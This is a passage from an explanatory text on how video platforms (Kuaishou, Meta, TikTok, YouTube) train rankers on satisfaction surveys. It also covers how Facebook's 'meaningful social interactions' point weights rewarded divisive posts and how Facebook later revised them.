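Kuaishou's survey collects no answers about videos that people swipe away after three seconds, which presumably include its worst recommendations. A model trained on the survey must therefore predict satisfaction with these videos without any examples of them. Meta's rule covers such videos, but some of the answers come from people who barely watched the video they are judging.

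A survey question also interrupts the viewer. Kuaishou shows its question at the bottom of the screen while the video plays, and the viewer can answer with one tap. Meta's question covers the feed after the video and includes a playable thumbnail as a reminder. The viewer can skip the question.

### What the question asks

Companies that say they measure satisfaction often measure different things. TikTok engineers describe the company's measure in *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a paper about limiting bad experiences on the app.

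| Company | What the question asks about a video | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | How the viewer rates it | One to five stars |
| Meta | Whether it was worth the viewer's time | Completely, mostly, somewhat, barely, not at all |
| Meta | How far it matches the viewer's interests | A great deal, a lot, a moderate amount, a little, not at all |
| Meta | How likely the viewer is to return for more posts like it | Very likely, likely, neither, unlikely, very unlikely |
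| Kuaishou | Whether the viewer is satisfied with it | Satisfied, dissatisfied, uncertain |
| TikTok | Whether the viewer liked it | Like, neither, don't like |

Li and colleagues argue that a question about interests measures fairly stable tastes, while a question about satisfaction measures the experience of watching one video. A football fan might say that a dull clip of a goalless draw matches their interests very well but that they are dissatisfied with it. The same fan might be delighted by a clip about beekeeping, a subject they never think about. A ranker trained on answers to the interest question would show this fan more dull football clips.

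Bakhshi and colleagues measured how closely answers to the three Meta questions agree. They put each question to a separate sample in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025 and received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. Within the same type of content, answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about time well spent and at 0.58 with answers about interests. Even the more closely correlated pair shares only about 40% of its variation (0.63 squared).

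The agreement also depends on the subject. For videos about learning, motivation and DIY, viewers' wish to return agreed more closely with "worth your time" (0.69) than with "match your interests" (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it agreed more closely with interests (0.65) than with time (0.51). Replacing one of these questions with another would therefore change a platform's feed more for some topics than for others. Only the question about returning improved the researchers' forecasts of who would come back the next day.

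The middle option means something different on each of these scales. "Neither likely nor unlikely" is neutral, with two favourable answers on one side and two unfavourable ones on the other. "Somewhat" worth your time is mildly favourable, because the scale runs from not worth it to fully worth it, with no option for saying that a video did harm. Three stars have no verbal label, so each viewer decides what they mean.

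Companies then have to turn these options into the yes-or-no labels that most prediction models need, and they differ in how they treat the middle option. YouTube groups three stars with the lower ratings. TikTok's model predicts whether a viewer would answer "I don't like it", so "neither" is grouped with "I like it". For Meta's model, Bakhshi and colleagues left neutral answers out of the training data, because including them made the model worse at telling favourable answers from unfavourable ones.

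### Why answers cluster at the top

Surveys about videos people have watched tend to collect many favourable answers, partly because the videos have already been filtered. The recommender has discarded most of what the viewer would dislike, the viewer has chosen what to click on or keep watching, and a rule like Kuaishou's removes the videos they abandoned at once. Yu and colleagues cite research by Marlin and others, who compared people's ratings of randomly selected items with ratings of items that people had chosen themselves. The ratings of self-chosen items were a skewed sample of opinion about the whole catalogue.

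Fans push the scores up further, because loyal viewers typically rate their favourite stars very highly in surveys. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher who studied YouTube, told Fortune (2019) that at a certain point creators are "preaching to the choir". One channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy had over 30 times more likes than dislikes on its five latest videos. A high rating from such an audience is weak evidence of how anyone else would respond.

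Some people also tend to agree or answer politely whatever the question. Bakhshi and colleagues tried to limit this by offering as many unfavourable answers as favourable ones and by varying their order.

If 85 percent of answers are favourable, a model can be right 85 percent of the time by always predicting "satisfied". Most of the useful information is in the other 15 percent, and in the difference between lukewarm and enthusiastic answers. A strict cutoff uses some of that information. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, Goodrow defines valued watchtime as time spent on videos the viewer considers valuable, and counts only videos rated four or five stars. He does not explain the cutoff, but it makes sense if people give three stars to be polite about a video that disappointed them.

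The next table uses invented numbers to compare valued watchtime with ordinary watch time. In this example, people watch a video for the same length of time whether or not they like it.

| Video | Average time watched | Share giving four or five stars | Valued watchtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded "top ten" list | 6 minutes | 30% | 1.8 minutes |
| Good tutorial | 3 minutes | 80% | 2.4 minutes |
| 40-second guide to unblocking a sink | 40 seconds | 100% | 40 seconds |

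Valued watchtime puts the tutorial first, ahead of the padded list that would lead on watch time. The guide to unblocking a sink comes last on both measures, even though everyone who watched it was satisfied. Valued watchtime subtracts the minutes people regret but does not reward a video for saving them time. A ranker that used only the predicted rating would favour the short guide, but it would also score a pleasant ten-second clip the same as an excellent documentary.

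Coordinated groups can also lower scores. Fortune reported that viewers sometimes sabotage a video by disliking it in large numbers and submitting negative survey answers. Random sampling makes this harder because viewers can't choose to be surveyed, but some members of a large enough campaign will be.

### Fewer than one answer per 10,000 views

According to Li and colleagues, Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5 percent of video views, and viewers answer fewer than 2 percent of the questionnaires. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watches 200 videos a day would see the questionnaire about once a day and, at the average response rate, answer it less than once every 50 days.

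Surveys collect enough answers for some purposes. With 10,000 answers from a fair sample, a company can estimate the overall share of satisfied viewers to within about one percentage point. Facebook receives thousands of answers a day. TikTok uses its surveys to monitor satisfaction over time and compare groups in A/B tests.

Ranking requires an estimate for each pair of viewer and video. At Kuaishou's rate, a video with 50,000 views would have fewer than five answers, and a new video would have none. Most viewers have never answered a question about anything like the next item in their feed. The shortage of answers also makes it hard to notice when one group of viewers dislikes something that most people enjoy.

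Li and colleagues say that companies limit the number of questionnaires because each one interrupts the user. People who see too many may also stop answering or tap at random, which makes each answer less informative.

### Correcting for people who ignore the question

When 98 percent of people ignore a survey, the other 2 percent may be unusual. Yu and colleagues noticed that some TikTok users were much more willing than others to submit answers, and that the two groups differed in how sensitive they were to problems with a video. Their remedy was inverse propensity weighting, which gives each answer a weight of

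1 / P(this person answers when shown the survey)

If people in a group have a one-in-fifty chance of answering the survey, each answer counts fifty times, so that it also represents the forty-nine similar people who did not answer.

In an invented example, TikTok shows a survey to 1,000 keen respondents and 1,000 reluctant ones.

| Group | Answers | Of which "I like it" | Weight per answer | Weighted likes |
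|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 200 | 160 | 5 | 800 |
| Reluctant | 20 | 10 | 50 | 500 |

The raw share of likes is 170 out of 220, or 77 percent. After weighting, it is 1,300 out of 2,000, or 65 percent. But the weighted share is more sensitive to individual answers. If one reluctant person changes their answer, it moves by 2.5 percentage points. Bakhshi and colleagues trimmed extreme weights in their own correction for this reason.

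A company also has to estimate each person's probability of answering the survey. TikTok trained a second model on who had submitted surveys in the past, and one of its most important inputs was how many surveys a person had already answered. Bakhshi and colleagues used age, region, length of membership and activity for their estimate. They adjusted the weights until respondents differed from everyone who had received the survey by less than 0.1 standard deviations on each characteristic.

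At TikTok, the correction improved predictions most for users reluctant to answer surveys. Yu and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. For the satisfaction survey, AUC rose from 0.742 to 0.766 overall and from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of users least likely to answer.

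These tests could include reluctant users only if they answered. Weighting works only if these users resemble non-respondents with the same characteristics, and they may not. If reluctant users respond only when a video delights them, their answers are too favourable, and weighting multiplies the error by fifty. Weighting also cannot correct careless answers, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may respond at random.

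The choice of correction can also change how successful an experiment looks. In TikTok's A/B test of a single feed change, the share of survey answers in which users called a video sexual fell by 1.44 percent before weighting and by 3.9 percent after weighting.

### Estimating the missing answers

In principle, a survey prediction model works like a model that predicts likes, except that it learns from survey answers. YouTube was using surveys in some form by 2016. A spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that the company changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". It judged satisfaction by several factors, including surveys, likes, dislikes and how often people shared a video.

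In 2019, Zhao and other YouTube engineers published more details of the method, describing a ranking system whose "satisfaction objectives" included survey data. A deep neural network predicted the survey responses, and the ranker used the predictions. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that YouTube holds back some responses from training and checks the model's predictions against them.

Christakopoulou and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system makes recommendations and learns from the rewards that follow. They added imputed satisfaction to rewards based on engagement, such as time spent watching. Imputed satisfaction is a model's estimate of a missing survey answer, so a recommendation could be rewarded for probably satisfying a viewer who was never surveyed.

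These models don't predict individual answers very accurately. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the answers people gave, although some did better. A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for 4 percent of the variation in answers. Some of the rest is unpredictable, because the same person might rate the same video differently on another day.

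A weak prediction can still help a ranker because the ranker chooses among many candidates. If predictions and survey answers both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.2, the candidate with the highest predicted score out of 100 will have a prediction about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Its expected answer will be 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations above average, a substantial gain over a random choice. This calculation assumes that the correlation holds among the highest-scoring items, where proxies are most likely to fail. It also compares the model with random choice, but an existing feed already selects for engagement, which produces some satisfaction.

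Several platforms found that a model's accuracy also varied by subject, such as between cats and politics, and by user. They suggested collecting extra survey answers where a model does badly, rather than using a simple random sample.

### Facebook's interest model

In January 2026, Meta described the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. The model predicts how users would answer the survey question about how well a video matches their interests. Facebook shows this question in a random sample of viewing sessions, weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, and converts the five-point ratings into yes-or-no labels.

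UTIS replaced a set of rules for guessing people's interests. The older approach grouped content into interest clusters and inferred a person's interests from the clusters they had engaged with, Lv, Hogg and colleagues explain in an abstract from the Wednesday poster session at RecSys 2025, a conference on recommender systems. Such rules are prone to a feedback loop. If the system shows someone cooking videos, they watch cooking videos, and this counts as proof of an interest in cooking.

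Meta tested both methods against survey answers. Precision, the share of predicted matches that viewers confirmed, rose from 48.3 to 63.2 percent. Recall, the share of real matches that the method found, rose from 45.4 to 66.1 percent. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were correct, rose from 59.5 to 71.5 percent.

Together the three figures imply that about 39 percent of the answers counted as a match, which lets us roughly reconstruct what happened to every 1,000 answers.

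| | Old rules | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to match, and the viewer agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Predicted to match, but the viewer disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Real matches that the method missed | 215 | 133 |

The old rules were slightly less accurate than a method that always predicted "no match", which would have been right about 61 percent of the time. UTIS is clearly better, but viewers still say that more than a third of the videos it picks out don't match their interests. About 39 percent of the survey answers counted as a match, which suggests that favourable answers need not dominate a survey. Meta does not state which points on the scale count as a match, and a strict cutoff would lower that share.

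UTIS is a small layer on top of the main ranking model, and its inputs include that model's predictions of engagement. This makes good use of scarce answers. The main model has already learned from an enormous number of views, so the new layer only has to learn how the predicted actions relate to interest. In simplified form, leaving out its other inputs, such a layer might calculate

log-odds of a match = b + c₁ × P(like) + c₂ × P(watch to the end) + c₃ × P(share) + …

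This closely resembles a value function, except that survey answers determine the weights. If people often watch a certain kind of video to the end and then say it doesn't interest them, training reduces the weight c₂.

Dependence on engagement predictions also limits what the layer can detect. The 40-second guide to unblocking a sink might attract no likes, shares or comments, and its predicted engagement could be close to that of a forgettable clip. If the layer used only these predictions, it would give both nearly the same score. Meta's engineers added information about users' behaviour, their interests and the content itself, which should help in some of these cases, but they have not published how much each input contributes.

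### Giving the prediction a place in the ranking

The simplest way to use a prediction is to add it to the value function. According to Yu and colleagues, TikTok's value function has a weighted term for each predicted survey answer, alongside the terms for likes, follows and other actions. Several of the predicted answers are complaints. Besides asking whether people liked a video, TikTok asks whether it is suitable for the platform. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" sees a second page of possible reasons, such as that the video is sexually suggestive, hateful, violent, disgusting, spammy or uninteresting. The model predicts how likely each viewer is to choose each reason, so a negative weight lowers a video's ranking for the people it would probably bother, but not for others.

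After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75 percent, dislikes by 2.57 percent, and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06 percent. These reductions are small, but the drops in reports and dislikes are useful supporting evidence because they come from buttons every user can press, not from the survey that trained the model.

Bakhshi and colleagues used a more cautious formula on Meta's video feed. Their model estimates the probability p that a viewer would say they are likely to return for similar posts, and the ranking score changes only when p is high or low:

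- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus α;
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p);
- otherwise, change nothing.

A video with p = 0.5 is unaffected. One with p = 0.3 loses 0.08β, and one with p = 0.1 loses 0.28β, so the penalty grows as the prediction worsens, while the bonus stays the same. The researchers chose the upper cutoff so that about 80 percent of the videos above it would get a favourable answer, and the lower cutoff so that about 60 percent of those below it would get an unfavourable answer. About two in five demotions would therefore be mistakes. The gradual penalty limits the effect of these mistakes, because a video just below the cutoff loses almost nothing.

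UTIS affects Facebook's feed at two points. In the final ranking, its score is one of the inputs to the value formula. Videos with high predicted interest receive what Meta calls a "modest boost", and those with low predicted interest move down. Meta also uses UTIS during retrieval to reorder its list of each person's interests and fetch more candidates that suit them, so survey answers also help decide which videos reach the final ranking.

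In A/B tests on more than 10 million users, Meta reported 5.4 percent more high survey ratings, 6.84 percent fewer low ones, 5.2 percent more total engagement and 0.34 percent fewer violations of its content rules. The rise in engagement is surprisingly large for a modest boost. Meta does not define total engagement in its announcement or say how long the tests lasted, so the figure is hard to compare with other companies' results. A gain mostly in likes and follows would also mean something different from a gain in viewing time.

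YouTube has published less about how its ranking uses survey predictions. In 2026, its help page for viewers lists satisfaction surveys as the last of eight primary signals, after watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes and several kinds of negative feedback. The page says surveys help the system understand "satisfaction, not just watch time", but also that the homepage relies primarily on watch history. Another help page, for creators, groups the signals into appeal (whether people choose a video), engagement (whether they keep watching) and satisfaction (whether they enjoyed it). Neither page gives any weights. Public sources show that YouTube has used survey predictions for years, but not how often they change which video ranks first.

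### How Kuaishou trains its ranker on the answers

Adding a survey score at the end does not change the main ranking model. Li and colleagues wanted survey answers to influence that model directly and continuously as they arrive. They argue that earlier methods adapt slowly because engineers first train a satisfaction model on old data and then add it to the ranker.

An alternative is to train one network on behaviour and survey answers together. But with thousands of views for every answer, nearly all the adjustments to the network's parameters would come from behaviour, and the answers would have almost no effect. Giving the answers much more weight could let a handful of them make the whole model unstable. Kuaishou's method, EASQ, tries to avoid both problems by giving the answers some parameters of their own.

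The first part is a small add-on to the lower layers of the network, built with a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large table of numbers W. LoRA adds a correction to W that is the product of two thin tables, B and A:

output = Wx + BAx

In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W has 262,144 numbers. With a width of 8, the thin tables have only 8,192 between them, about 3 percent as many, so a few answers can train them more easily than the full table.

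The network splits above these layers into two branches, each with its own group of small networks called experts. The main branch learns from behaviour which of two videos a person would prefer. The satisfaction branch learns from questionnaires to score videos that people called satisfying higher than those they did not. Both branches take the original output and the LoRA correction as input, but the engineers restrict training so that behaviour cannot change the LoRA tables and the satisfaction branch cannot change W. This keeps a large volume of clicks and watch time from erasing what the model learned from the questionnaires.

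The second part is a preference loss, which carries the lesson over to the main branch. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is, and training tries to reduce it. Kuaishou adapted this one from direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on people's choices between two answers. It takes a satisfying video and a less satisfying one, and calculates

loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log(y⁺/s⁺) − log(y⁻/s⁻)])

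Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the main branch's scores for the better and worse videos, s⁺ and s⁻ are the satisfaction branch's scores, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the main branch scores the wrong video higher, with y⁺ = 0.4 and y⁻ = 0.5, while the satisfaction branch gives s⁺ = 0.6 and s⁻ = 0.3. The loss is 0.740. If training reverses the main branch's scores, to 0.5 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.717. Over many pairs, such adjustments lead the main branch to give higher scores to videos that people say satisfy them. The satisfaction branch serves as the reference point. The standard method keeps its reference fixed, but the satisfaction branch keeps learning from new questionnaires, so the reference changes along with users' tastes.

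Kuaishou ranks real feeds using only the main branch's output, not the satisfaction branch's. Survey answers influence the order of videos through the LoRA correction and the preference loss used to train the main branch. Removing each part tested made the results worse, and removing LoRA did the most harm.

Li and colleagues then ran a seven-day A/B test on 5.1 percent of the main traffic, in two settings within the product. The control group used the existing ranking model.

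| Metric | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| Likes | +0.50% | +0.24% |
| Comments | +0.18% | +0.98% |
| Forwards | +2.18% | +2.05% |

Every metric moved in the direction the company wanted in both settings. The researchers describe the improvements as statistically significant but publish no margins of error. They interpret the additional viewing as a sign of lasting value rather than a short-term effect. Seven days is too short to establish that, since content that is harder to stop watching could also lengthen viewing for a week. Their interpretation is more plausible because satisfied answers also rose and because forwarding, which takes some effort, grew faster than watching.

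Li and colleagues also checked whether the questionnaire was valid by comparing answers with behaviour. People who said they were satisfied with a video had engaged with it more than they usually did, and people who said they were dissatisfied had engaged with it less. This rules out random tapping by most viewers, but it doesn't show that the answers are right when they disagree with behaviour. Those cases justify interrupting Kuaishou's viewers with a survey, since watch time and likes would otherwise be enough.

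Kuaishou trained EASQ on answers about satisfaction and then counted more satisfied answers, which shows that the ranker learned to increase the answers it was trained on. Also asking a separate group whether the videos were worth their time would have been a stronger test, because it could have shown whether the improvement extended beyond the original wording. Answers to Meta's questions had correlations of around 0.6, so one kind of answer could easily improve while another got worse.

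## Meaningful social interactions at Facebook

A company can also survey people once to decide how much each ordinary action should count, then rank by those actions. Facebook did this at the end of 2017. It asked tens of thousands of people which responses from others they found meaningful, gave points to likes, comments, shares and messages, and made the total the main target of its News Feed. It called the metric meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Many of the documents that Frances Haugen leaked concern this change.

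### The announcement and its two motives

Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, publicly announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (January 2018). Facebook already used reactions, comments and shares to rank posts. It would now also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, such as a request for travel tips or a news story that starts a conversation. Posts from friends and family would take priority over posts from publishers and businesses, which would lose reach because space in the feed is limited. Mosseri expected Pages whose posts drew few comments or reactions to lose the most. He also promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

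Facebook justified the change with research on well-being. A month earlier, its *Hard Questions* (2017) had reviewed studies of social media and said the company wanted to be a place for meaningful interactions with friends and family. Fortune's *Facebook Admits Social Media Can Harm Your Mental Health* (2017) summarised the main findings. In one experiment, students who passively read Facebook for ten minutes reported worse moods than students who posted or talked to friends. In another study, people who clicked more likes and links reported worse mental health. But exchanging messages and comments with close friends was associated with better well-being.

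These studies support contact with close friends. They give no reason to encourage comments between strangers, and one of them counts against likes.

Facebook gave less publicity to its other motive, which was concern about declining engagement. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal report on the leaked papers, found that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. The number of "original broadcast" posts, the company's term for what people write about their own lives, had been falling for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped it. Staff feared that people would eventually leave. According to a data scientist's 2020 memo, the teams that studied the decline "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they concluded that video and other professionally made content was probably part of the problem.

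Employees saw protecting users' well-being as compatible with Facebook's business interests. One said in a training video that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn its users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Mark Zuckerberg said publicly that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and that this would be good for the business in the long run.

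But the two motives require different tests. The change succeeds at improving well-being if people feel better, and at reviving posting and commenting if they post and comment more, regardless of what they say to each other.

### How Facebook set the points

Facebook decided in November 2017 to make meaningful interactions its goal and wanted the metric ready by the end of the year. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz, describes an internal note from 21 December whose writers asked how they could use rigorous research to weigh a like against a comment in little more than a month.

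Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five of its largest countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who had responded than about the kind of response, and Facebook used this finding to adjust how much weight it gave to relationships. Many also placed a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the person resharing and that person's own friends.

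Facebook based the point values on both the survey and experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. It used the experimental results to predict how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of response. A comment could therefore earn a high value because it encouraged its recipient to post again, whether or not anybody enjoyed reading it.

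The note listed these weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A contribution counted as "significant" if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Shares and messages also counted if they had a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor for the relationship between the two people: 0.5 if they belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

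The press accounts disagree about replies to event invitations. Metz reports that an RSVP was worth 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for an RSVP and 5 for a "reply to an invite". They may have seen different versions of the scale, which Facebook revised several times.

In an invented example, a woman tells her friends that her dog has died, and a stranger posts a provocative remark about immigration. Her post receives only "love" reactions, and the stranger's receives only "angry" ones. The example assumes a factor of 1 for friends.

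| | Points each | Friend's post | Stranger's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 4 → 20 | 30 → 150 |
| Plain reshares | 5 | 1 → 5 | 10 → 50 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 3 → 90 | 12 → 360 |
| Total | | 135 | 580 |
| Closeness factor | | × 1 | × 0.3 |
| MSI | | **135** | **174** |

If both posts had drawn the same responses, the stranger's would have scored only 40.5. The closeness factor lowers the score of a stranger's post, but the post can overcome this by drawing 3.3 times as many points as the other post. This one draws 4.3 times as many, mostly from twelve comments.

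The scale does not measure the content of comments. "So sorry, Anna" is too short to count as significant, while "You people have no idea what you're talking about" qualifies. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the note described no survey about the content of posts or comments, and that Facebook was trying to capture something "really hard to reduce to a metric". Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts, thought that such a large change needed thousands of tests. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had run three tests at different strengths before launch, and that MSI was no "sea change" because ranking already used likes, comments and shares.

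### From points to a ranked feed

The points measure past interactions, so to rank a feed, Facebook had to predict how many points a post would generate if shown to a particular person. Part of that prediction covered the viewer's own likes and comments. Another part, which employees called "downstream MSI", covered what would happen if the viewer reshared the post. A post ranked higher if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

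Facebook has not published the exact calculation, but in simplified form it would be

downstream value = P(viewer reshares) × points expected further along the chain

Suppose a viewer is equally interested in a friend's holiday photos and an inflammatory article. Each is expected to generate 3 points from her own actions, and she has a 2 percent chance of resharing either. A reshare would generate about 10 more points for the photos and about 500 for the article. The downstream term therefore adds 0.2 to the photos' score and 10 to the article's, for totals of 3.2 and 13. She sees the article first because other people are likely to argue about it, even though she is no more interested in it than in the photos.

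MSI also affected decisions outside the value function. Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact more with friends and family. Teams that wanted to launch changes unrelated to comments now had a reason to check how those changes affected MSI.

### Use, satisfaction and well-being

Zuckerberg's forecast that people would spend less time on Facebook seems to have been at least partly right. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform fell, but an internal note from November 2019, quoted by Metz, lists time spent looking at News Feed among the metrics that rose during 2018. Both could be true if people spent less time on Facebook overall but more in News Feed, or if the two sources cover different months.

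The change more clearly achieved Facebook's business goals. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. According to the 2019 note, MSI was "beneficial for most metrics", including revenue. But by April 2018 Facebook had found that MSI was reducing daily use among Android owners in India, and that recommending more videos could make up for the loss. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video.

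To find out what users thought of the new ranking, Facebook compared people who had it with a holdout group that did not. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 document reporting that MSI ranking increased the number of people who chose the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. If 200 people in every 1,000 had chosen the top answer before, 201 would choose it afterwards. According to a later document, the effects on satisfaction with News Feed, on its relevance, and on whether it showed people who mattered to the user were barely significant or not significant, even in large samples. The last result fits poorly with Facebook's presentation of the change as a way to bring people closer to their friends.

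Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare the new ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being, which it had promised the change would improve. If half the respondents had been in each group, the survey would have had a good chance of detecting a difference as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. General well-being rarely changes in ranking experiments of any kind, so the result does not show that MSI did worse than other ranking changes.

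In other surveys, which Facebook's data scientists ran repeatedly during the summer of 2018, many users thought the quality of their feeds had declined. This need not contradict the small rise in satisfaction. The holdout experiment compared two groups at the same time, whereas the summer surveys asked people whether their feeds had got worse, so other changes on Facebook could affect their answers. One of those changes was in what publishers posted, which a comparison with a holdout does not pick up.

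### What publishers and parties learned to post

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official in the autumn of 2018 to complain that the most divisive content was now doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

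The point values explain his experience. If all 13,000 shares were plain and all 16,000 comments were long enough to count as significant, the comments would make up 88 percent of the post's points, and a comment attacking BuzzFeed would earn as many points as one praising it.

Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 percent in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's staff took his complaint seriously. That November, a researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and then found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites. This was a correlation, and a story about something important can attract both clicks and angry comments. The researcher worried that, because publishers could see what succeeded, some would "take the path that maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

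Political parties told Facebook that they had already adapted to the new algorithm. An internal report from April 2019 described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had even shifted their policy positions to ones that did better on the platform.

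These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that campaigns viciously has a reason to blame an algorithm. Spain was also in conflict over Catalan independence, which could have made its politics nastier regardless of Facebook. Still, parties and publishers in several countries described the same change at about the same time, and it is the change one would expect from the points.

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among them. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues documented, several participants from other platforms said they had also found that heavily shared items tended to be of lower quality, especially those with long chains of shares or high predicted downstream engagement.

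The change also had some good effects. Users found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances, and an internal memo described it as more trustworthy too. Facebook's researchers objected to the points for comments and reshares, but not to the closeness factor.

Facebook defended the change in public. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", many of which had been growing for decades. This is surely right, but the claim in the internal memos was narrower: that the new formula rewarded people for making divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, came closer to answering that claim when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team to track them down.

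### Corrections to the formula

The integrity team tried several ways to weaken the incentive. Early tests showed that reducing the downstream term for health and "civic" content, roughly politics and social issues, curbed the spread of false posts. Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. She wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI had become a guardrail metric, so a change designed to reduce harm could go ahead only if people kept commenting and sharing at about the same rate.

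Employees continued to test the idea for emergencies. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook plan, set out a month-long test in most of the countries, excluding the United States, that the company considered most at risk. One group of users would have a feed without downstream MSI for any kind of content. For another, Facebook would slow the spread of posts that were being reshared in quick succession, and a third would see fewer posts that were two or more reshares away from the original. The team preferred these measures to classifiers because Facebook's civic classifiers missed a lot of civic content in those countries, and because slowing all reshares did not require anyone to judge individual posts.

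Facebook had decided in 2017 that each emoji reaction would count for five likes, reasoning that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed stronger feeling. Nieman Lab (2021) reproduced an exchange from the time in which an employee asked whether this would fill News Feed with more controversial content. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to press "angry" to show dislike. Pressing it led the ranker to show more posts of the same kind.

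By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content. Staff proposed giving each emoji its own weight, but managers rejected this at the last minute. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Equal weights were not neutral, because an angry reaction then counted as much as a loving one in deciding whether to show someone a post.

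Facebook had already cut every reaction from five points to four in 2018. It cut them all again in 2020, to one and a half, and that September it gave the emojis separate weights. The next table applies each step to the two invented posts and keeps the rest of the formula the same. The last row shows a 2021 change that affected only political content.

| Weights in force | Friend's post | Stranger's post |
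|---|---|---|
| 2017: every reaction 5 | 135 | 174 |
| 2018: every reaction 4 | 131 | 165 |
| 2020: every reaction 1.5 | 121 | 142.5 |
| September 2020: "angry" 0, "love" 2 | 123 | 129 |
| 2021: no credit for comments or shares on political posts | 123 | 6 |

Without the angry reaction, the stranger's post loses most of its lead, but its twelve comments keep it ahead. The angry emoji got most of the press attention, but the comment weight added more to this post's score from the beginning.

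After Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and their activity did not fall. The reaction's rarity helps explain why activity held up. A 2020 document recorded 429 million angry reactions a week, against 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2 percent of the points from those three buttons, although they mattered a great deal to certain posts.

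Facebook had no precise way to choose the new weight. According to a proposal from July 2020, staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". Facebook also stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments, such as a lone full stop, which had been worth 15 likes each.

Facebook could demote a post it judged harmful by halving the post's ranking score, but this did little to posts with very high scores. The average score was a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as much as a billion. A post with that score would still rank first after being halved, and an employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

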